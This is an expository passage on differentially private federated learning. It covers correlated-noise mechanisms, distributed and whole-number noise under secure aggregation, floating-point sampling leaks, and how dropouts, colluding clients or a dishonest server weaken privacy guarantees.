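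### Noise that later rounds take back

The methods above get a stronger privacy guarantee from the same noise, but the noise itself can also be changed. Each global model is the starting model minus a multiple of the total of all the sums so far, so its accuracy depends on the noise in that total. With fresh noise in every round, the noise in the total after T rounds has T times the variance of one round's noise.

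A server that remembers its noise can do better. Suppose there are two rounds, with true sums x₁ and x₂, and each phone takes part in only one of them and can change its sum by at most 1. The server draws two independent noise values z₁ and z₂, both with variance 1, and releases

y₁ = 0.8·x₁ + z₁ and y₂ = 0.6·x₁ + x₂ + z₂.

A phone from the first round shifts y₁ by at most 0.8 and y₂ by at most 0.6, which the composition rule combines into √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1. A phone from the second round shifts only y₂, by at most 1. Both have μ = 1, the same as with fresh noise.

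The server gets the running totals by post-processing:

- After round 1, it estimates x₁ as 1.25·y₁. The noise in this estimate is 1.25·z₁, with variance 1.56.
- After round 2, it estimates x₁ + x₂ as y₂ + 0.5·y₁. The noise is z₂ + 0.5·z₁, with variance 1.25.

With fresh noise, the variances would be 1 and 2. The first model is noisier than that, but the second is less noisy, because the second round cancels 60% of the noise left by the first. An observer who sees both models learns nothing beyond y₁ and y₂, since both models are computed from these.

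The general method is the matrix mechanism. Let X hold the sums from all rounds and Z the independent noise values, one row per round. Let A be the matrix that turns the sums into running totals, with ones on and below the diagonal. The server chooses two matrices with A = BC and releases

B(CX + Z) = AX + BZ.

Privacy depends only on how far one client can move CX, since multiplying the noisy result by B is post-processing. Accuracy depends on BZ, the noise in the running totals. In the example, the rows of C are (0.8, 0) and (0.6, 1), and those of B are (1.25, 0) and (0.5, 1). For longer runs, software searches for the B and C that give the least noise.

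An older method, which uses a binary tree, adds noise to the totals of single rounds, pairs of rounds, groups of four and so on, then builds each running total from these noisy totals. With 1,024 rounds, a phone that takes part once appears in 11 groups, so each group needs 11 times the variance of the fresh noise that would otherwise be added in each round. After 1,023 rounds, the running total combines 10 groups and has a noise variance of 110, compared with 1,023 for fresh noise, so the standard deviation is about a third as large. In the first round, however, the variance is 11 times as large as with fresh noise.

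Researchers call this approach DP-FTRL, after follow-the-regularised-leader, an algorithm that chooses each model from the sum of all past gradients. According to *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025), this algorithm is the same as ordinary gradient descent when the parameters are unconstrained, so the method is DP-SGD with correlated noise. It doesn't rely on random sampling, which makes it attractive for training on phones that may join or drop out at any time.

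The guarantee depends on how often a client takes part. If a phone joins both rounds in the example, it shifts y₁ by 0.8 and y₂ by 1.6, a combined shift of 1.79, compared with 1.41 with fresh noise. Adding enough noise to make up for this cancels the whole gain in the final model. Practical versions therefore require a minimum number of rounds before a client can take part again. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) adds that privacy accounting can no longer treat each round as a separate mechanism, so the server has to keep track of participation as well as old noise.

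### Correlated noise without a trusted server

In the two-round example, the server knows z₁, so it could subtract z₁ from y₁ and recover x₁ exactly. The method therefore gives privacy against people who receive the models, but not against the server. Google's keyboard has used DP-FTRL in this way. Phones sent their updates through secure aggregation, but Ball, Bell-Clark and colleagues note in *Secure Stateful Aggregation* that Google's view of the training was not differentially private.

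Generating the noise z₁ jointly would solve this if no single party knew it. But the phones that drew shares of z₁ in round 1 have usually left by round 2, when the protocol has to subtract part of it. Ordinary secure aggregation adds up what the current clients send and stores nothing for later rounds. *How to DP-fy Your Data* identifies this as an obstacle to strong formal guarantees in large deployments.

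The server could store the old noise in masked form and use it in later sums. In an early version of their work, Bienstock and colleagues warn that such a server could omit some of the noise or rescale the masked updates, and so learn more about the current round than it should.

The final version, *DMM* by Bienstock, Kumar and Polychroniadou (2024), passes the noise from one group of phones to the next instead. Their Distributed Matrix Mechanism works like this:

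1. Each phone in the current group clips its update and draws a noise share. It splits both into secret shares and distributes them among the group.
2. The phones add up the shares they receive. Each now holds one share of the group's total update and one of its total noise, and too small a group of them learns nothing about either.
3. They combine these with their shares of the noise from earlier rounds, using the weights in B, and send the results to the server. The server can reconstruct only the new noisy total.
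4. They split their shares of the noise again and pass them to the next group, which will need them for its own round.

The simplest way to pass on secret shares creates a lot of traffic. Each of n phones must split its share into n pieces, so with 64 phones each number turns into 4,096 pieces. Bienstock and colleagues pack many numbers into each set of shares, which keeps the traffic per number constant as the group grows.

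They measured the cost for a model that predicts the next word in posts from the programming site Stack Overflow, with 64 phones per round:

| Method | Computation per phone and round | Traffic per phone and round |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary secure aggregation, fresh noise | 0.06 s | 16.2 MB |
| Matrix mechanism with tree noise | 0.41 s | 25.1 MB |
| Matrix mechanism with optimised noise | 7.69 s | 4.68 GB |
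| Tree noise, shares passed on the simple way | not reported | 11.4 GB |
| Optimised noise, shares passed on the simple way | not reported | 2.13 TB |

The optimised version needs the noise from up to 2,052 earlier rounds, while the tree version needs only about 11 stored totals. That accounts for nearly all of the 186-fold difference in traffic. Transferring 4.68 GB for one round of training is impractical on a phone, so the tree version is the realistic one. In the early version's tests on handwritten characters, the tree version was only slightly less accurate than the optimised one.

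On the Stack Overflow task, the mechanism was five to six percentage points more accurate than the best earlier method with joint noise, and about as accurate as the best method with a trusted server. On FEMNIST, the gain was about four points. All methods were compared at equal client-level ε. In the Stack Overflow test, each phone could appear at most once every 342 rounds, or six times in total.

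The comparison even favours the earlier method. The earlier method's ε is lower because clients are selected at random and the attacker is assumed not to know who took part, while the Distributed Matrix Mechanism's ε doesn't rely on sampling. Against a server that knows the participants, the earlier method would need more noise, and the gap would be wider. As with other methods that add noise to updates, the phones can also train for several local steps. In the early version's experiments, each phone made a full pass through its data before clipping.

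Ball and colleagues leave the stored values with the server, but encrypted under a key that nobody holds in full. The phones in each group hold shares of the key and pass them on to the next group in random pieces. Their protocol has two operations:

- To store a value, each phone encrypts its contribution with its share of the key. The server adds up the encrypted contributions, which gives an encryption of the total.
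- To reveal a result, the server computes a weighted sum of the stored values while they are still encrypted. The phones then each supply a part of the decryption, which opens that weighted sum and nothing else.

The phones pass on only key shares, which are short however large the model is. For 10 million parameters of 16 bits each, 1,000 phones per round and 1,000 rounds, each phone sends the server 34.9 MB, which is 1.74 times the size of the unprotected vector. With 10 million phones per round, this rises to 53.0 MB. An encrypted vector of 1,000 numbers is 8 to 20 times as large as the original, but at most 41 KB.

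These figures cover communication only, and Ball and colleagues didn't train a model with the protocol. Since it can reproduce the central method's noise almost exactly, accuracy should be similar, apart from the effects of rounding and the extra noise that allows for dishonest clients. To store less data, Ball and colleagues restrict C so that each release mixes only a limited number of recent rounds, which reportedly reduces accuracy only slightly. Bienstock and colleagues expect this protocol to need less communication than theirs, but expect theirs to compute faster because it uses secret sharing without this kind of encryption.

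A third option is for the server to store the noise where its operator can't read it. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* runs the correlated-noise method inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that shields its memory from the rest of the machine. Clients must trust the hardware and its manufacturer, but they don't have to pass secrets from round to round.

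## What changes when noise must be added in whole numbers?

The calculations so far used continuous noise, but secure aggregation adds whole numbers modulo a limit R. Clients therefore have to round their updates and draw noise in whole numbers. Rounding can increase an update's norm, which raises the sensitivity. A sum beyond the limit also wraps around to a wrong value.

### From an update to whole numbers

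Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021), in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, worked out a complete procedure for update-level noise. The clients and the server first agree on a grid step h, the real value that one whole number stands for. A round then goes like this:

1. Each client clips its finished update to length C.
2. It rotates the update. It flips the signs of the coordinates according to a random pattern that everyone knows, then multiplies by a Walsh–Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all 1/√d or −1/√d for d parameters.
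3. It divides every coordinate by h.
4. It rounds each coordinate at random to one of the two nearest whole numbers. For example, 6.3 becomes 7 with a probability of 30% and 6 otherwise, so the result is right on average.
5. It adds a whole-number noise share to each coordinate.
6. It reduces each result modulo R, and secure aggregation adds up the clients' values, again modulo R.
7. The server reads values above R/2 as negative numbers, multiplies by h and reverses the rotation.

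Clipping sets the sensitivity to C, and the rotation doesn't change it because it preserves length. The rotation is there to keep any one coordinate of the sum from growing too large. Without it, 100 clients with updates of length 1 could all put their full length into the same coordinate, which would then sum to 100. With a million parameters, the rotation spreads each update over all coordinates, so each coordinate sums to only about 0.1.

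Rounding is the step that raises the sensitivity. In the worst case it lengthens the update by h√d. With C = 1, h = 0.001 and d = 1,048,576, the length could grow from 1 to 2.02, and the clients would need twice as much noise. Kairouz and colleagues have each client repeat the random rounding until the length is below a stricter limit, which at their default setting is

√(C² + h²d/4 + h·(C + h√d/2)).

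That is 1.12 in the example. Each attempt succeeds at least 39% of the time, and repeating it introduces a small bias.

*Distributed HDMM* (Sedimo, Lashua and colleagues, 2025), a system for answering statistical queries on distributed data, drops the fractional part of each value instead. This truncation never lengthens a vector, so removing a client changes the sum by no more than before truncation. But it always moves values towards zero, so the errors add up over many clients instead of cancelling.

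Clients have to round before they add noise. If they rounded afterwards, each client's local guarantee would still hold, since rounding would be post-processing. But the joint proof would no longer apply, because the sum of separately rounded values is not a function of the noisy total that the proof covers.

Reducing modulo R costs no privacy, since the server could compute the same result from the full sum. It can only damage accuracy.

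### One coordinate, with and without a wrap-around

The table shows a single coordinate after the rotation for three hypothetical clients that use a grid step of 0.01. It leaves out the masks, which cancel.

| | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.063 | 0.127 | −0.034 | 0.156 |
| Divided by 0.01 | 6.3 | 12.7 | −3.4 | 15.6 |
| Rounded at random | 6 | 13 | −3 | 16 |
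| Noise share | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Noisy value | 8 | 12 | −2 | 18 |
| Modulo 64 | 8 | 12 | 62 | 82, which wraps to 18 |
| Modulo 32 | 8 | 12 | 30 | 50, which wraps to 18 |

With R = 64, the server can represent sums from −31 to 32, so it reads 18 correctly and gets 0.18. Of the 0.024 error, 0.02 comes from noise and 0.004 from rounding.

With R = 32, the range is only −15 to 16, so the server reads 18 as 18 − 32 = −14 and gets −0.14, which has the wrong sign. The wrap-around shifts the result by R·h = 0.32, and the server can't detect it because −14 is a valid value. Checking each client's value wouldn't help, since all three noisy values were within the range. When the server reverses the rotation, the error spreads over every parameter of the model.

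### How many bits each coordinate needs

A coordinate that can take R values needs log₂R bits, so 16 bits allow 65,536 values. For a given number of bits, a smaller grid step makes wrap-arounds more likely, while with a larger step, rounding adds more to the length of the updates. Kairouz and colleagues choose the step so that the range covers a set number of standard deviations of the sum.

The earlier example of 100 clients shows how these two effects interact. Let C = 1, let the total noise be 5 and let the model have 1,048,576 parameters. If the range covers four standard deviations on each side, it has to be 40 wide. Rounding raises the sensitivity by some factor f, so the noise must grow by f too, which widens the range and the grid step by the same factor. Ignoring small terms, f must satisfy

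f² = 1 + 400·d·f²/4^B,

where B is the number of bits.

| Bits per coordinate | Extra noise needed |
|---|---|
| 14 | No amount is enough |
| 15 | 28% |
| 16 | 5% |
| 18 | 0.3% |

At 14 bits, any increase in noise requires a coarser grid, which raises the sensitivity by more than the added noise offsets. By the same formula, doubling the noise or quadrupling the number of parameters requires one more bit. At 16 bits, about 66 of the million coordinates still wrap around in each round, but this adds only about 0.4% to the total squared error.

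In experiments by Kairouz and colleagues, 16 bits or fewer were essentially enough to match the accuracy of continuous noise added by a trusted server. They trained an image classifier with a million parameters on handwritten characters, and two language models on Stack Overflow posts. With 12 bits, the language model that predicts a post's tags failed to converge at every privacy level except ε = 15.

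In a larger test with 1,000 clients per round and 18 bits, the other language model predicted the next word correctly about 25.2% of the time. That run used noise of only 0.07 times the clipping norm. Even noise of 0.3 times the norm gave an ε of about 234, so this run had practically no formal privacy protection. The ε values also assume that the attacker doesn't know which clients took part, but the server does know.

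For the image classifier, 16-bit values reduce the upload from 4.1 MB to 2.1 MB, before the overhead of secure aggregation. The saving is proportionally smaller for the tag model because the rotation requires the number of coordinates to be a power of two, so clients pad its 5,000,500 parameters with zeros to 8,388,608. That brings the upload to 16.8 MB, compared with 20 MB for unpadded 32-bit numbers. Kairouz and colleagues prove that a rotation based on the discrete Fourier transform would spread the update just as well with at most one zero of padding, but leave testing it to future work.

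### Which kinds of noise keep their form

Unlike shares of continuous normal noise, shares of whole-number noise don't always add up to noise of the same kind.

The discrete Gaussian gives each whole number x a probability proportional to e^(−x²/(2t²)), where t is roughly the standard deviation in grid steps. One discrete Gaussian protects a sum as well as continuous noise of the same scale, but the sum of several is not itself a discrete Gaussian. Kairouz and colleagues proved that it is extremely close to one. For N shares with t at least 1/2, the probability of any total differs from that under a single discrete Gaussian with variance Nt² by a factor of at most e^b, where

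b = 5·(e^(−2π²t²·1/2) + e^(−2π²t²·2/3) + … + e^(−2π²t²·(N−1)/N)).

For two shares with t² = 3, b is below 10⁻¹².

They state the resulting guarantee in concentrated differential privacy, a measure that also adds up over rounds. Its parameter, here called κ, equals μ for continuous normal noise. If rounding limits each update to a length of Δ grid steps, then

κ ≤ Δ/(√N·t) + 2b√d.

The first term is what continuous noise would give, and the second accounts for the imperfect sum. With 100 clients and a million parameters, noise shares of one grid step can increase κ by as much as 0.56, which would nearly quadruple a target of 0.2. With shares of two grid steps, the increase is below 10⁻¹³. In the 16-bit example above, each share is about 820 grid steps, so the increase is negligible.

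Agarwal, Kairouz and Liu (2021), in *The Skellam Mechanism for Differentially Private Federated Learning*, avoid the problem by using Skellam noise. A Skellam random number is the difference between two independent Poisson random numbers, which describe counts of random events. Sums of independent Poisson numbers are also Poisson, so sums of independent Skellam numbers are also Skellam, and the proof doesn't need a correction term. Clients can draw the noise with the Poisson sampler in standard software. The privacy loss isn't exactly that of normal noise, so they calculate it numerically and prove a sharp bound on it. They report the same trade-off between privacy and accuracy as for continuous normal noise, even at low precision.

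The Poisson-binomial mechanism, which Chen, Özgür and Kairouz proposed in 2022, adds no separate noise. Each client turns a coordinate into the bias of a coin, flips the coin a fixed number of times and reports the number of heads. The sum of these counts follows a Poisson-binomial distribution, the distribution of the number of heads among coins with different biases. Sums of Poisson-binomial numbers are again Poisson-binomial, which is what secure aggregation needs. Heikkilä calls the distribution infinitely divisible, meaning that it can be split into any number of independent, identically distributed parts. Strictly, no distribution with a limited range has this property unless it is constant.

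| | Discrete Gaussian | Skellam | Poisson-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form after summing | Almost the same | The same | The same |
| Extra privacy cost of summing | At most 2b√d | None | None |
| Range of one client's value | Unlimited | Unlimited | Limited by the number of flips |
| Can the sum wrap around? | Yes | Yes | Not if R exceeds the total number of flips |

An older method, cpSGD, adds binomial noise to each client's value. Because binomial noise has a limited range, some outputs are possible with a client's data and impossible without it, so the privacy loss can be infinite. Kairouz and colleagues identify this as a barrier to using cpSGD with modern privacy accountants.

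### Why small numbers don't help clients that take several noisy steps

Mechanisms that need only a few bits were designed for clients that send a single noisy gradient or a finished update with noise added once. Heikkilä points out that the saving disappears when clients add noise at every local step and then send the difference between two models. The client may round its gradients to 16 bits, but it stores the model in 32-bit numbers, so the update also uses 32-bit numbers and the limit R must be large enough for it. Heikkilä's experiments used Skellam noise with 32 bits.

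Clients that train with plain SGD could avoid part of this overhead. If the learning rate, grid step and rotation stay the same within a round, the update is a multiple of the sum of the client's whole-number noisy gradients, so the client can send that sum instead. After ten steps, the sum is at most ten times as large as a single gradient can be, so it needs at most four extra bits. With momentum or a changing learning rate, the update no longer lies on the common grid.

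Cutting the number of rounds usually reduces traffic more than cutting the bits in each upload. If longer local training cuts the rounds by a factor of ten, as in Heikkilä's CIFAR-10 experiment, whose accounting is disputed, traffic falls by 80% even if each upload doubles in size.

Clients can add noise once to a whole update and still send it at low precision. In the experiments by Kairouz and colleagues, each client trained on its whole local dataset before it clipped, rounded and added noise to its update, and 16 bits per value were still enough.

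### How floating-point noise breaks the guarantee

Software for DP-SGD usually draws "continuous" noise as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits and so can take only certain values. If one dataset has a true sum of 0 and its neighbour a true sum of 1, their possible noisy outputs may differ in the last digits. An output that only one dataset can produce reveals which dataset was used, however large the noise is. Mironov showed in 2012 that standard implementations of Laplace noise leak in this way.

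Whole-number noise avoids the problem if the sampler can reach every grid point, but it can still leak in other ways. For example, Jin and colleagues showed in 2022 that the time a discrete Gaussian sampler takes can reveal information about the noise.

In *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* (August 2026), Fu and Wang found the same kind of failure in systems where several parties jointly generate noise that none of them knows. Many of these systems draw a standard random number on a fixed grid, then multiply it by the noise scale.

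Multiplying the noise by a scale of 3 leaves gaps, because the noise can then only be a multiple of three grid steps. Suppose the true total is 20 grid steps with Alice's record and 21 without it. An output of 26 is possible with her record, where the noise would be 6, but not without it, where the noise would have to be 5. Adding several such noise values doesn't fill the gaps, since a sum of multiples of three is still a multiple of three.

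Fu and Wang's attacker knows two candidate datasets, as in the definition of differential privacy. The attacker checks which of them could have produced the output and, if both could, picks the likelier one. They tested the attack on two systems:

- Orchard answers queries over many users' data. In a clustering query, the attack succeeded almost every time when ε was at most 0.5 per release.
- DP-BREM+ is a federated learning system in which clients jointly generate normal noise. With 100 clients and a network of 26,010 parameters for recognising handwritten digits, the attack identified the right dataset every time when the noise scale was at least 2. The total ε was supposed to be about 1. At the largest noise level, an attacker who ignored the gaps was right only 61% of the time.

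More noise makes the attack easier, because a larger noise scale leaves larger gaps. A larger clipping norm has the same effect, even though it doesn't change the stated ε.

The released code of both systems lacked the noise samplers that their papers describe, so Fu and Wang built the samplers from the descriptions. The attack shows that the stated guarantee is false, but not that someone without the two candidate datasets could extract a record.

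The parties could close the gaps by rounding the true total to the noise's coarser grid, which loses accuracy, or by drawing the standard number with more digits, which slows the protocol. Neither repair has a complete proof, because the protocols only approximate the logarithms and cosines they need to generate the noise.

### A sampler that fills the grid

Fu and Wang draw the noise directly as a whole number of grid steps. For Laplace noise with a scale of t steps, the parties do the following:

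1. They jointly flip one biased coin for each binary digit of the number, without any party learning the result. Digit i is 1 with probability e^(−2^i/t)/(1 + e^(−2^i/t)), counting from i = 0.
2. They combine the digits into a random number in which each value is e^(−1/t) times as likely as the one before.
3. They flip two more secret coins, one for the sign and one that decides whether the noise is zero.

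To generate normal noise, the parties draw a fixed number of Laplace candidates, accept or reject each with a probability chosen so that the accepted ones follow a normal distribution, and secretly select the first accepted one. Fixing the number of candidates in advance prevents the running time from leaking information.

This sampler needs no logarithms or multiplication by a noise scale. Fu and Wang prove that it is secure if the coin flips are secure and all parties are honest-but-curious, even if all but one of them pool what they know. Because the coins are independent, the parties can flip them all at once. In tests with two parties on a simulated long-distance connection, the sampler was 217 to 706 times as fast as an earlier discrete sampler based on secret sharing, and 2 to 10 times as fast as one based on garbled circuits.

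They then trained DP-BREM+'s digit classifier with 16 parties and compared the sampler with ordinary noise shares. Colluding parties can subtract their own shares, so the H honest parties' shares alone must provide the full noise. With all 16 parties adding shares, the variance of the total is 16/H times what the guarantee requires.

| Honest parties among 16 | Total noise compared with the target |
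|---|---|
| 16 | 1 |
| 8 | 1.4 times |
| 4 | 2 times |
| 1 | 4 times |

The new sampler matched the accuracy of noise from a trusted server at every ε. With noise shares, accuracy fell as the number of honest parties fell, and with one honest party the model was unusable at every finite ε.

The accuracy comparison does not include the sampler's running time or network traffic. In a separate speed test with 16 parties, generating one normal noise value took 0.24 seconds and 15.1 MB of traffic over a long-distance connection. At that rate, noise for the network's 26,010 parameters would take about 1.7 hours and 390 GB per training round, while parties that draw their own shares need almost no time and no traffic. The sampler is practical for a few statistics or a very small model, but not yet for a large network.

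### A guarantee that depends on cryptography

Differential privacy normally holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power. The joint guarantee towards the server is weaker, because the server also receives the masked messages. Such an attacker could find the seeds behind the masks and remove the masks.

The guarantee therefore has to be computational, meaning that it covers only attackers with limited computing power. Let V be everything the server sees in a run with Alice's data and V′ the same without it. For every feasible test A that the server might apply,

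Pr[A(V) = 1] ≤ e^ε·Pr[A(V′) = 1] + δ + (1 + e^ε)·ν,

where ν is the largest advantage that a feasible attacker can gain in telling the real messages from ones that reveal only the sum. At the typical cryptographic settings mentioned earlier, the last term is negligible for any reasonable ε. Kairouz and colleagues treat secure aggregation as a black box that reveals nothing but the sum, which amounts to setting ν to zero.

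If someone breaks the masks, only the local guarantee remains, and its μ is ten times as large in the example of 100 clients. A server could also store the masked messages and unmask them later, for instance with a quantum computer large enough to break the standard Diffie–Hellman key agreement.

Someone who has only the global models has no masked messages to attack, and the noise in the models protects the clients however much computing power that person has.

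## What if clients drop out or collude, or the server cheats?

The joint guarantee depends on the noise shares of all clients, so it weakens if some shares never reach the sum or the attacker already knows them, even if nobody breaks the masks. In the running example, the 100 clients' noise shares each have a standard deviation of 0.5 and combine to a standard deviation of 5. This gives μ = 0.2 for one round and μ = 1 for 25 rounds against someone who sees only the sums.

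### When 30 clients vanish

Suppose 30 clients lose their connection after all 100 have chosen their shares. Secure aggregation removes the leftover masks, and the server gets the correct sum of the other 70 updates. That sum contains only 70 noise shares, with a standard deviation of

√70 × 0.5 = 4.18.

If 30 clients drop out of a round, μ for that round rises from 0.2 to 1/4.18 = 0.24. If 30 drop out of every round, μ after 25 rounds is 1.2 instead of 1, and ε at δ = 0.00001 is 5.4 instead of 4.4.

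Jiang, Wang and Chen (2022), in *Taming Client Dropout and Improving Efficiency for Distributed Differential Privacy*, measured how realistic dropouts affect privacy. They simulated dropouts using the availability of 100 unreliable phones from a log of 136,000 devices, and trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients per round. The clients chose their shares of the noise for a total ε of 6, but after 150 rounds the true ε was 8.6. Stopping as soon as ε reached 6 stayed within the target, but across two image datasets it lowered accuracy by 19% to 29% relative to training without privacy.

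The server can't replace the missing noise with its own, because it would see the sum before adding any, and the joint guarantee is supposed to hold against the server.

### Replacing the missing noise

The simplest remedy is for every client to add a larger share of the noise. If the clients expect at most 30 dropouts, 70 shares must supply all the noise, so each needs a standard deviation of 5/√70 = 0.60. If nobody drops out, the total noise has a standard deviation of 5.98, 20% more than necessary. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) lists this surplus as an open problem. SYNAPSE's five clients use the same remedy, sizing their shares so that three are enough.

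Guessing the dropout rate is also hard. When Jiang, Wang and Chen sized the shares for a 50% dropout rate, the result was close to the best possible on CIFAR-10, but with the same guess on CIFAR-100, which has more classes, the model lost 16% of its accuracy.

In Hyades, clients add enough noise to cover the maximum number of dropouts, then take back the surplus once they know who has left. Each client's noise is the sum of several independent pieces. With four clients, a target total variance of 1 and at most two dropouts, each client's pieces have variances of 1/4, 1/12 and 1/6.

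| Dropouts | Pieces each remaining client keeps | Variance per client | Variance in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 4 × 1/4 = 1 |
| 1 | 1/4 + 1/12 | 1/3 | 3 × 1/3 = 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/6 | 1/2 | 2 × 1/2 = 1 |

To remove a piece of noise, a client sends the server the short random seed that generated it, and the server regenerates the piece and subtracts it. The clients share these seeds with each other in parts beforehand, so the server can still remove the pieces if a client drops out partway through. With 100 clients, this adds about 0.6 MB of traffic per client, regardless of model size. Sending the corrected noise in full would take 1.2 GB for a model with 500 million parameters.

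In tests with up to 40% dropouts, ε stayed at 6, and accuracy was at most 0.9 points lower than with the original, insufficient noise. Rounds took up to 34% longer when nobody dropped out, but only up to 12% longer with 30% dropouts, because the server then had less noise to remove. For larger models, Jiang, Wang and Chen more than made up for this delay by splitting the update into chunks, so that computation and uploads overlap.

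Removable noise gives a dishonest server a new way to cheat, by underreporting dropouts. If 30 of 100 clients have left and the server claims that nobody has, the other 70 reveal all their removable pieces, and the noise falls back to 4.18. Hyades therefore has each client sign the round number when it sends its update. The server must pass these signatures on, and clients stop the protocol if the signatures don't match the announced list of dropouts.

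Clients can also avoid the recovery step by giving up secure aggregation. In *Correlated Privacy Mechanisms for Differentially Private Distributed Mean Estimation* (Vithana, Cadambe and colleagues, 2024), clients agree in advance on normal noise that mostly cancels in the sum, then send their noisy vectors straight to the server. If a client drops out, the noise it would have cancelled stays in the sum, which reduces accuracy but not privacy. When everyone responds, the error is about as low as with a trusted server. With up to 30 dropouts among 100 clients, the paper's formulas give a squared error that is 30% of the error with local noise but 21 times the error with joint noise and secure aggregation, ignoring constant factors.

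*Dropout-Robust Mechanisms for Differentially Private and Fully Decentralized Mean Estimation* (Sabater, Ben Mokhtar and Ramon, 2025) uses a similar idea without a server. Each participant repeatedly averages its value with those of its neighbours, starting from a noisy version and cancelling its own noise in later messages. A participant who drops out early leaves some of its noise uncancelled. To keep that remainder small, participants add their private value a little at a time, so they never need very large noise to hide it. The guarantee depends on who talks to whom, and it can fail if everyone keeps the same neighbours and the attacker constantly watches at least two honest participants.

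### Clients who pool what they know

Each client knows its own noise share. If 30 of the 100 clients tell the server their shares and updates, the server can subtract them, leaving only the other 70 shares to protect Alice. Against the server, μ is then 0.24, as with 30 dropouts. Anyone outside the colluding group still sees the sum with the full noise of 5, because the colluding clients did add their shares. If they add no noise, everyone sees a sum with only 70 shares of noise.

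To keep the guarantee with only H honest clients, their shares alone have to supply the full noise of σC. If each share has standard deviation s, this requires √H·s = σC, so

s = σC/√H.

All N clients have to add this larger share, because nobody knows who is honest. The noise in the sum then grows to σC·√(N/H).

| Honest clients among 100 | μ with shares of 0.5 | Share needed for μ = 0.2 | Noise in the sum with that share |
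|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 90 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 5.3 |
| 70 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 6.0 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 1.58 | 15.8 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 50.0 |

The noise shares must allow for dropouts and colluders combined. With 100 clients, allowing for 30 dropouts and 20 colluders means using the shares for 50 honest clients. If half the clients might collude, the squared error from noise doubles, and the average would need 141 clients instead of 100 to be as precise as before. The last row of the table is the same as local noise. In the August 2026 study of noise sampling, a model trained by 16 parties was unusable when the shares had to allow for 15 colluders.

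Protecting against a small number of colluding clients requires little extra noise. In Hyades, tolerating collusion by about 1% of clients takes only 1% to 2% more noise variance.

The privacy guarantee can weaken sharply once the number of colluding clients passes secure aggregation's own limit. In Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol, an honest client never releases both kinds of shares for the same client's masks. But a dishonest server can collect both kinds by telling some clients that client 1 has dropped out and others that it hasn't. Suppose the server needs shares from 67 of the 100 clients to rebuild a key. If 34 clients collude with it, they supply 34 shares of each kind, and two separate groups of 33 honest clients supply the rest. The server can then remove every mask from client 1's update, leaving it protected only by that client's own noise. μ is about 0.24 with 33 colluders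 but can rise to 2 with 34.

### A server that chooses the participants

A round of 100 clients can include 34 colluders even when most of the population is honest, because in most systems the server picks who takes part. Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lotto* that if 1% of 100,000 clients work with the server, it can fill a round of a few hundred with them.

In one of their calculations, 70 of 700 clients trained in each of 50 rounds, and 40% of the participants added no noise. The planned ε was 6, but the true ε was 11.8. Losing 40% of the noise variance raises μ by 29%, which would raise ε from 6 to about 8.4 at δ = 0.001. Jiang, Wang and Chen got 8.3 with 40% of clients dropping out in a similar setup. The difference between 8.3 and 11.8 probably comes from the accounting.

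*Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) considers the extreme case, in which the server controls every participant except one. The server knows what all the others contributed, so it can subtract their contributions from the sum and recover the target's update with only the target's own share of the noise. Secure aggregation still works as designed, but there are no other honest clients among whom to hide the target.

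This requires the server to add devices it controls to the population, which is plausible. According to Boenisch and colleagues, Google researchers once added 189 such devices to the training of the company's phone keyboard for a study. Boenisch and colleagues also consider a few employees acting together, who might cheat in only a handful of rounds.

Their experiments combined this with changes to the global model that made the updates more revealing. With 50 participants holding 20 images each, the server could recover 87% of the target's images individually when the target was the only honest participant. It recovered 40% when 10 participants were honest and none when 40 were.

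These percentages don't apply to the running example. In most of the reconstructions that Boenisch and colleagues show, the total noise was only 0.1 times the clipping norm, so a single round would have had μ = 10 even with an honest server. With 100 participants, each noise share was about 0.01 times the clipping norm, a fiftieth of the 0.5 in the example. The experiments show that a server can reduce the protection to one noise share, but they don't show what it could reconstruct when that share is 0.5.

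The noise does stop a related attack, in which a dishonest server sends each client a different model, chosen so that everyone except the target computes an update of zero. Without noise, the sum would reveal the target's update. But the other clients still add their shares of the noise, so the total noise is still 5.

### What the local guarantee is worth

A client's own noise stays in its message whatever the server and the other clients do, so the client keeps at least its local guarantee. This guarantee holds for any global model that the server sends, because the client clips before it adds noise. But it requires the client's software to clip and add noise correctly, and Boenisch and colleagues note that the company running the server usually writes that software too.

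In the example, the floor for one round is μ = 2, ten times the joint figure. A single dishonest round is enough to do most of the damage. After 24 honest rounds and one in which the server isolates client 1, the total is

μ = √(24 × 0.2² + 2²) = 2.23,

or an ε of about 11.4 instead of 4.4.

The floor gets weaker as more clients join, because each adds a smaller share of the same total.

| Clients | Noise share | μ for the sum | μ for one isolated update |
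|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 6.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 20 |

With 25 clients, the floor still gives meaningful protection in a single round, but with 1,000 or more it gives practically none. Clients can improve the floor by adding more noise. For example, if the 100 clients double their noise shares to 1, the floor improves from μ = 2 to μ = 1, but the noise in the sum doubles to 10. Boenisch and colleagues advise people who distrust the server to add enough noise for a local guarantee or not take part.

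### Checking who takes part

Lotto, a system by Jiang, Ye and colleagues, is designed to stop the server from hand-picking participants. Each client uses its secret key and public information about the round to compute a random number that it can't influence. The number determines whether the client joins, and it comes with a proof that other participants can check. This keeps the share of dishonest clients in a round close to their share of the population. If 1% of the population is dishonest, a round of 100 clients contains about one dishonest client, and μ is 0.201. The checks make rounds less than 10% longer.

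*Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022) describes a protocol in which the server selects the clients, and the clients can use a public blockchain to verify that the selection was random.

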